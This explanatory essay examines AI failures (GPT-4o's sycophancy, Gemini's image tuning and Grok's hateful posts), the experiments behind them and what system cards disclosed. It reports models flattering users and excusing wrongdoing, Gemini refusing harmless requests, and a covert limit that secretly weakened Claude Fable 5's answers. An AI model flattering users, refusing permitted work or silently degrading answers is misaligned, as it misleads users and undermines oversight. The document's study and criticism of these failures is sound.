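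Both of these experiments relied on simulated users. The closest evidence from real users is in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving chatbots in production. The developers built models to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or continue the chat. In a small study, the predictions agreed well with the developers' usual preference score. But after a failed experiment, they decided not to use the predictions as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, and kept them only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers.

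One of the developers' reasons suggests that thumbs data can teach flattery even when nobody means to reward it. Users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was likely to be thanking them or wishing them good night. They may have been rating help from several messages earlier, but the prediction model learned to associate the click with the pleasantries. The developers compared the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy.

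### Why flattery does well in an A/B test

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, on how flattery affects the people who receive it. The version that *Science* published under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a third experiment, which brings the total to 2,405 participants.

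In the live experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. The model had hidden instructions to treat the person's conduct as either justified or unjustified. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a prepared reply that took one view or the other. The table shows how average ratings changed when the reply sided with the participant instead of disapproving.

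| What participants rated | Imagined disputes | Live conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to make amends | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the reply | 9% to 15% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher in the first experiment | 13% higher |

An A/B test between these two models would probably have favoured the flattering one on both user ratings and return visits. GPT-4o's HH version did well on similar measures. The harm, an apology that somebody never makes, occurs outside the chat and does not appear in the company's data. A larger test would not have helped, because adding users reduces random error but not the bias caused by people's liking for agreement.

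Participants also gave no warning that anything was wrong, describing the flattering model as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. Stanford's account of the research (2026) suggests that people may miss sycophancy because the models rarely said outright that the user was right. When asked about a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, one model called the conduct "unconventional" but attributed it to a sincere wish to understand the relationship.

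The experiments probably overstate how much people would prefer a flattering update over an ordinary chatbot, because they compared flattery with replies that condemned the participant. Some of the preference may come from a dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. They also measured what people intended to do after one exchange, so their results can't be used to test Piper's guess that users tire of flattery.

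The research shows that GPT-4o sided with people in the wrong well before April 2025. For the imagined disputes, the researchers chose Reddit posts in which the November 2024 version had cleared a poster whom readers blamed. Other companies' models did the same, and the 11 models tested cleared the poster in an average of 51% of such cases. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises a related test, also of 11 models. In 48% of moral conflicts, the models affirmed whichever side the user took, a result that a consistent moral view could not produce.

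### How far a rewarded habit spreads

OpenAI had rewarded playful language only under the Nerdy personality, but its models also began to mention goblins when they weren't using that personality. Other researchers have also found that training in a narrow setting changes behaviour elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues trained their model on emotional conversations in Chinese, and it became more lenient about quarrels described in English. Williams and colleagues found that harmful habits learned in one kind of conversation consistently appeared in closely related kinds, and often in quite different ones. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper in *Nature*, in which Ibrahim and others found that training models to be warm made them more likely to accept factual errors in emotional contexts.

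The closest parallel to the goblins is the version of Zhang and colleagues' experiment in which the model could see the user's goal. Like the Nerdy prompt, the stated goal indicated when a habit would earn a reward. The model cleared at least 96% of people who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. The habit also spread slightly to others, as the model cleared about three percentage points more of the at-fault people who had asked for honesty. The goblins similarly appeared outside the Nerdy personality.

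The two cases differ in how the habit changed outside its original setting. OpenAI reported that goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, whereas the Qwen model became less lenient with users who stated other goals. Rewards may explain the difference. Undeserved praise could displease a user who wanted to reflect on a mistake, so training discouraged it there. An irrelevant mention of a goblin in an ordinary answer probably lowered the reward for OpenAI's model only slightly, if at all.

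OpenAI also suspected that recycled answers kept the habit growing, and there is some indirect support for this. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined training data that a "teacher" model had helped to produce. To measure sycophancy, it counted how often a model gave in when a user insisted that its answer was wrong, using 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study had answered correctly. Depending on the teacher, a model could become more likely to give in even though its training data was neutral.

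If verbal habits spread in the same way, deleting every training example that contains the word "goblin" would not be enough, because the remaining examples could still pass on the playful style that leads the model to mention goblins. This is uncertain because OpenAI was using a different method, reusing answers in supervised fine-tuning, and mentioning goblins is a different habit from giving in to a user.

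### A few lines of instructions

The live experiment by Cheng and colleagues is evidence that short instructions can strongly affect a model's answers. Telling GPT-4o that the user's conduct was "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", or the opposite, was enough to change which side it took. But those instructions stated the desired conclusion, unlike the lines that xAI blamed for Grok's posts.

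*Don't Change My View* (2025) tested whether its method for detecting ideological bias, developed on short artificial prompts, also worked on a long commercial one. The researchers rewrote a copy of the published Grok 4 system prompt to favour a conservative Christian worldview. Their results suggest that the method still worked. Because they rewrote only one prompt, the test can't show how many lines it takes to change a model's politics, or which kinds of line matter most.

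Neither experiment fits the Grok case. The New York Times's test of Grok's dated prompts came closer, but it measured political slant, while xAI needed to explain hateful output. A direct test would run Grok on the same posts with all eight combinations of the three lines that xAI quoted, each either present or absent. Repeating each combination many times would show how often Grok produced hateful replies and whether the lines had a worse effect together than separately.

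Outsiders can no longer run that test on the original model because Grok 3, the version current on 8 July 2025, is no longer available to query, according to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026). The paper compares some saved Grok 3 answers from February 2026 with Grok 4.3 answers from July. On the first test question, Grok 3 took a position in 8% or fewer of its answers, while Grok 4.3 did so for 34% of the users who presented themselves as strongly liberal. Grok had clearly changed, but the paper could not determine whether xAI intended this.

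### From a possible cause to the actual one

These experiments make OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o episode more credible, because they show that training on users' approval can produce a flattering model that passes ordinary tests. But they also support other explanations. Ordinary preference data can favour agreement, so the reward signals that OpenAI already used may have contributed. Cheng and colleagues' results also support the possibility that OpenAI favoured flattery by picking the most popular candidate. Training for warmth could have a similar effect. Any of these causes, alone or in combination, could have made GPT-4o sycophantic, and demonstrating one in a laboratory does not rule out the others.

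The size of the effect in GPT-4o is also uncertain. In the simulations, users' reactions supplied all or nearly all of the reward, while in OpenAI's training the thumbs data was one signal among several. The researchers also trained fairly small models, and studies disagree about whether size makes sycophancy worse. Shapira and colleagues cite work that found larger models more sycophantic, but *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* reports that, across 17 models, larger size and training for reasoning made models more resistant.

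OpenAI could narrow down the causes of the April update's sycophancy without retraining a model. Using the method of Shapira and colleagues, it could write agreeing and correcting answers to questions on which the update became more sycophantic, then score them with each of its reward signals separately. If only the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scored the agreeing answers higher, that would be good evidence that this signal was responsible. If the older signals also scored them higher, OpenAI's account would need revising.

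## What system cards said before and after

OpenAI knows what its reward signals are, so it could score answers with each one. Outsiders first read about the signals in May 2025, nine months after the company published a system card for GPT-4o. Readers can compare the three companies' later disclosures with that card, Google's technical report on Gemini and xAI's early safety documents to see how much was already public.

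### GPT-4o: a card about voice

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is dated 8 August 2024, about three months after the model's launch. It focuses on spoken conversation, which was new, and describes each layer of safeguards for it. In rare cases, the model had imitated the user's voice, so OpenAI trained it to speak only in approved voices and added a classifier to cut off any other voice. In English-language tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and 96% of its alarms were correct. OpenAI also disclosed that it had instructed the model not to sing.

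The card says much less about the kind of training that went wrong in April 2025. It explains that post-training aligns the model "to human preferences", which could mean the preferences of paid raters, users' thumbs-up clicks or both. The sections on training and safeguards do not list reward signals or their weights, or include a test for sycophancy.

The card does contain a rule for blocking a launch. OpenAI rated the model's ability to cause severe harm in four areas (cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, persuasion and acting autonomously) and would not deploy a model rated "high" in any of them until safeguards had lowered the rating to "medium". GPT-4o barely reached "medium" for persuasion and was rated "low" for the rest. The persuasion test measured whether the model's articles and conversations changed people's political opinions. A flattering model that confirms what its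 users already believe could easily pass, because it changes no opinions.

OpenAI came closer to the later problem in a passage on emotional reliance. In early testing, it had seen users speak to the model as if they had a bond with it, such as by saying "This is our last day together." It warned that a model that remembers details about its users could encourage over-reliance, and promised further study. Nine months later, OpenAI had still not made that research part of its launch process.

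The outside experts who tested GPT-4o for its system card finished in late June 2024, ten months before the faulty update. A card from that summer could not have mentioned a reward signal that OpenAI added the following April, but it could have explained that OpenAI combines several reward signals, or which tests can stop a launch, if those practices were already in place.

### Gemini: a report on a different image system

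Google's technical report on the first Gemini models, *Gemini*, came out in December 2023, two months before the image feature. It was more informative about training than OpenAI's card. Google explained that it trained its reward model using a weighted sum of scores for helpfulness, factuality and safety, and first tried different mixtures of training data on smaller models. OpenAI did not describe its own weighted rewards until 17 months later.

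Google also wrote that the reward model's training data had to balance examples where refusing was the better answer against examples of helpful answers. A poor balance can make a chatbot refuse harmless requests, which was the second of the two faults Raghavan later admitted.

Google wrote in the report that Gemini could produce images directly, without an intermediate description in words that might limit what it could express. But the image feature that failed in February 2024 relied on Imagen 2, a separate model that draws from a text prompt. Critics suspected that Google had added words to that prompt, a step that the design in the report did not have.

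Google described Imagen 2's safeguards in announcements and on a web page. Its *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2*, which accompanied the feature's launch, listed guardrails against violent, offensive and sexually explicit pictures, and filters against pictures of named people. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 2* adds that Google ran safety checks on the training data, users' prompts and the finished images. The Decoder had reported much the same when Google announced the model in December 2023.

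The launch announcement included every aim that Raghavan later gave for the tuning except showing a range of people. A May 2025 copy of Google DeepMind's page attributes Imagen 2's lifelike results to "the natural distribution of its training data". This claim is about visual style, but a reader might have thought it meant that Google had also left the mix of people alone.

Google later rewrote *Gemini* (2023), which now acknowledges "the system around" the models in the Gemini app. This system connects the models to tools, and filters and ranks their responses. The report also mentions guidelines for reducing bias by "providing content that reflects our global user base", which resembles Raghavan's explanation for showing a range of people. Google added that it tests every version released in its products against its safety policies. The new account of post-training leaves out the weighted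 sum.

Even the revised report would not have prepared a reader for the pictures. Its impact assessments for the models that Google sells to developers cover tasks in which the model reads text, images or video and answers in words. Its bias tests concern pronouns, stereotypes and captions. Google said it limited these tests to cases where desirable and harmful behaviour are well defined, because a good response usually depends on context. Who should appear in a picture of a medieval court also depends on context. Google had 164 employees from 24 countries test the paid version of the chatbot with more than 1,400 queries, but its account of these tests does not mention requests for pictures.

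### Grok: frameworks before cards

When xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, the closest thing it had to a safety document was an eight-page draft framework from the same month. The draft set out the company's safety priorities, benchmarks and deployment considerations, according to a TechCrunch passage quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that xAI missed its own 10 May deadline for finishing the framework, citing the watchdog group The Midas Project. xAI (2025) dated the finished Risk Management Framework 20 August, 102 days after the deadline and six weeks after Grok's antisemitic posts.

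Grok 4 also launched without a system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted this with Musk's long-standing warnings about the dangers of AI. Futurism reported that Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor OpenAI, complained that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. He pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and China's DeepSeek usually publish system cards. Despite Barak's ties to a competitor, anyone could confirm that Grok 4's card was missing.

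Other companies had published cards late. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A week earlier, a spokesperson had said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". OpenAI had published the card for Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks, weeks after launch.

A system card published at launch might not have helped much with Grok 3, because the February and May failures came from later changes to the system prompt, and cards rarely include prompts. But readers could have learned from it who was allowed to edit the prompt and whether anyone reviewed the edits, which people most wanted to know after both failures.

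### The disclosures compared

The table sorts ten facts from the three cases by how much was public beforehand. "Vague" means an earlier document mentioned the subject without stating the fact.

| Fact disclosed after the failure | What was public before | Later source | Status before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI combines several weighted reward signals | GPT-4o card: training aligns the model to human preferences | OpenAI, May 2025 | Vague |
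| OpenAI used thumbs ratings as a reward for the April update | Nothing in the card's account of training | OpenAI, May 2025 | Absent |
| OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy | Card: a list of tests for other risks | OpenAI, May 2025 | Vague |
| Tests that blocked launches dealt mostly with malicious users | Card: a launch rule for four severe risks | OpenAI, May 2025 | Vague |
| Memory can make sycophancy worse | Card: memory may encourage over-reliance | OpenAI, May 2025 | Vague |
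| Google tuned Gemini to avoid violent or sexual pictures and real people | Launch announcement: similar guardrails | Raghavan, February 2024 | Already stated |
| Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people | Nothing in the launch announcement | Raghavan, February 2024 | Absent |
| Gemini became too cautious | Gemini report: training must balance refusals against help | Raghavan, February 2024 | Vague |
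| The official text of Grok's system prompts | No card or official copy, though Grok would repeat its prompt | xAI, May 2025 | Absent |
| Code could add instructions that were not in Grok's published prompts | Published templates with gaps for code to fill | xAI, July 2025 | Vague |

Six of the ten facts were vague, three were absent and one was already public. Dividing the facts differently would change the totals, but vagueness would probably still be the most common result. It is also the hardest to notice. A reader of the GPT-4o card could see that OpenAI had tested the model's voice, persuasiveness and hacking skill, but would have noticed that sycophancy was missing only if they had thought of it themselves.

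The gaps have three causes, and each calls for a different remedy. xAI had no card for Grok 3, so it could have started by writing one. OpenAI's card covered a version of GPT-4o many months older than the one that failed, so readers needed an update. But a newer card of the same kind would still have left out the reward signals, because OpenAI had chosen not to describe that layer in any detail. Google's case combined two of these causes, because its report covered a different image system and its announcement of the one that failed omitted the tuning to show a range of people.

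### What later cards added

OpenAI's card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, had a section on sycophancy. OpenAI had scored how sycophantic answers were in realistic conversations and used the score as a reward signal in training. The GPT-4o card had lacked this kind of detail. On a fixed set of messages, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o among free users and 75% less often among paying users.

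These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. The percentages are relative, so they do not show how common sycophantic answers were. OpenAI also trained the model to do well on a sycophancy score and then reported one. If the same grader produced both scores, GPT-5 may partly have learned what that grader overlooks. The tests on real conversations are more reassuring because OpenAI did not choose the messages, although it still had to decide which answers counted as sycophantic. Zhang and colleagues found that a standard sycophancy test missed most of the damage, which is a reason for caution.

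xAI had published a card for Grok 4 by November 2025, when it described its tests of the next version as largely similar. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 17 November and covers three categories: potential for abuse, "concerning propensities" and dual-use capabilities. Within days of the update, Grok was ranking Musk above LeBron James for fitness. A card published at launch can report a tendency that the developer has thought to test, but users may still be the first to find a particular form of it.

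By the following spring xAI had changed its categories. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, lists malicious use and loss of control as the two main risks. xAI also assessed the model's capabilities in weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Grok's worst episode of 2025 does not fit these headings well. The users who received antisemitic replies in an ordinary thread were not misusing Grok, and posting slurs because of retired instructions is not a loss of control in the usual sense. The sexualised pictures of real people that Grok made that winter fit malicious use better, because users were asking for something harmful.

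Google has also published fuller documents about its image models. *Imagen 3*, a technical report, is dated 13 August 2024, two weeks before Google announced that Gemini would generate images of people again. It describes how Google removed unsafe, violent, low-quality and AI-generated images from the training data and gave less weight to near-duplicates. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* describes similar steps and adds that Gemini models wrote some of the captions. These details about training data wouldn't show whether an app rewrites a user's request before the image model receives it, a question Google left open in February 2024.

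### Which of OpenAI's promises outsiders can check

OpenAI's promises of May 2025 were unusually specific, and some of them should have left traces in its later documents.

| Promise | Public sign since then | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | Results in the GPT-5 card | Yes |
| Improve fixed tests and A/B tests | Both kinds of result for sycophancy in the GPT-5 card | Partly visible |
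| Test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec | The sycophancy results cover one of its rules | Partly visible |
| Announce subtle updates and list known limitations | Rollback notice for o4-mini; dated monthly updates beside the cards | Partly |
| Block launches over personality, deception or reliability | The GPT-5 sycophancy results do not show what score would have stopped the launch | Unclear |
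| Give hands-on testers more weight | None that would show how much weight they carry | Unclear |
| Offer an opt-in "alpha" phase | OpenAI planned this only "in some cases" | Unclear |

OpenAI said it had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle", and it promised to communicate better. It has since issued documents for updated versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 that directly address the problem of outdated system cards.

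GPT-5.5's fondness for goblins is a counterexample, because OpenAI explained it only after outsiders had spotted the instruction meant to suppress it. The fondness was a known fault, though perhaps not a limitation worth listing. OpenAI had promised to treat personality faults as a possible reason to stop a launch, and it made no exception for harmless ones.

OpenAI conceded in May 2025 that its reviews of general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its reviews of the severe risks it already tracked. It publishes ratings for those risks and a rule about what each rating means. A comparable rule for behaviour, such as a sycophancy score above which OpenAI won't release a model, would let readers check its most important promise.

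### A hidden limit that a card disclosed

Anthropic disclosed an unpopular safeguard before anyone had discovered it, in the 319-page system card released with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In one paragraph, Anthropic said it would weaken Fable's answers without telling the user when the model detected requests related to cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models. The card described this limit as "not visible to the user" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). When Fable received a restricted request about cybersecurity or biology, by contrast, it openly passed the user to a less powerful model.

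The card was by far the easiest way for the public to learn of the limit, which Anthropic estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Outsiders would have had great difficulty detecting it from the answers. Someone sending requests typical of that traffic would need about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of triggering the limit even once, and would then have to distinguish a deliberately weakened answer from one that was merely disappointing. AI researchers would trigger it much more often, but they too would struggle to tell a hidden restriction from an ordinary mistake.

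Researchers objected within hours. Lambert called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, said Anthropic would increase the imbalance of power by hindering others while it kept using its best model for frontier research.

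Anthropic announced the next day that it would make the limit visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It would send flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, notify the user each time, and give developers using the API a reason for the refusal. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought dropping this category of refusals entirely would be much better. Howard's complaint about power still applies, since a visible restriction hinders outside researchers as much as a hidden one.

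Anthropic's reason for hiding the limit was partly technical. If users see a notice whenever a classifier fires, they can reword a request until the notice disappears and learn where the boundary is. A visible classifier therefore has to catch many rewordings, which takes time to build and risks blocking more innocent requests. A hidden classifier gives no such feedback, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly and launch sooner. When it made the limit visible, it warned that users might see more false alarms. The tradeoff is real, but with the hidden version, people received worse answers without knowing that they should look elsewhere.

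Because the system card covered the runtime layer, experts who read the long document closely were able to find one paragraph and get the policy changed in about a day, without an investigation or a leak. The case also gives developers a reason not to disclose such policies. Anthropic's own disclosure led to the accusation of secrecy, and a company that had weakened its model's answers without mentioning it might have escaped criticism altogether.

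### Surveys and legal duties

Broader evidence suggests that disclosure has not improved steadily. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a survey by academic researchers, scores AI companies out of 100 on what they publish about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may come from new questions and companies added to the survey. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers found that companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. A high score doesn't guarantee that a company disclosed the fact that mattered in a later failure.

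Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has required developers of the most powerful models to publish a report when they release a new or substantially changed model. The largest of these developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law limits to events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The law does not require developers to publish their reward signals, system prompts or tests for sycophancy. An update like the one to GPT-4o might count as a substantial change, but the developer could meet the law's reporting requirements without mentioning sycophancy.

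SB 53 also requires the largest companies to follow their own published safety policies. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI almost immediately violated its August 2025 policy by releasing Grok Code Fast 1. The law had not yet taken effect. In December, xAI (2025) replaced the policy with a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and declared that it complied with SB 53. Because the requirement depends on what each company's policy says, a company that promises less has less to comply with.

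European rules require more disclosure, but mostly to regulators. Under the EU's AI Act, developers must document how they trained a general-purpose model and what they designed it to optimise for, which comes close to requiring a list of reward signals. The EU's AI Office can ask for this documentation. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the accompanying voluntary code of practice also agree to send the Office a report on each of their most capable models, including the system prompt and the principles the model should follow. The public may receive only a summary. After another failure like GPT-4o's, European officials could compare a company's explanation with its earlier documentation, while everyone else would have to rely on the published system card.

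### Why developers withhold detail

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Readers can test both reasons against the facts that developers released after later failures.

Competition is a weak reason for hiding the general design. Google had described its weighted rewards in 2023, before OpenAI described its own, and Lambert recognised OpenAI's review procedures as standard practice when the company later explained them. Competitors would have gained little from reading about either in the GPT-4o card. Competition is a stronger reason for hiding the exact weights, because finding good ones takes costly experiments. OpenAI kept them private even in its postmortem.

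The safety case for secrecy is strongest for filters, as Fable 5's limit illustrates, and less clear for system prompts. The revised Gemini report lists extracting a system prompt among the privacy attacks that Google's testers consider, whereas Anthropic and xAI have chosen to publish prompts. Publication carries some risk, since an abuser who read Grok's rules on sexual images would know to hide any sign of intent. But it also let a safety specialist criticise those rules in public, and abusers could have found the same weakness by trial and error.

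An attacker probably couldn't exploit the news that OpenAI had no sycophancy test. People who know that thumbs-up clicks affect training might organise false ratings, but OpenAI published that fact in 2025 and evidently accepted the risk. The missing test was mainly embarrassing. OpenAI may also not have thought it worth mentioning, since it wasn't treating personality as a safety matter when it wrote the GPT-4o card.

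SB 53 lets a company remove material from its published documents to protect trade secrets, public safety or cybersecurity, but the company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. If OpenAI had applied that rule to the training section of the GPT-4o card, it could have told readers that the reward weights existed while keeping the weights themselves private.
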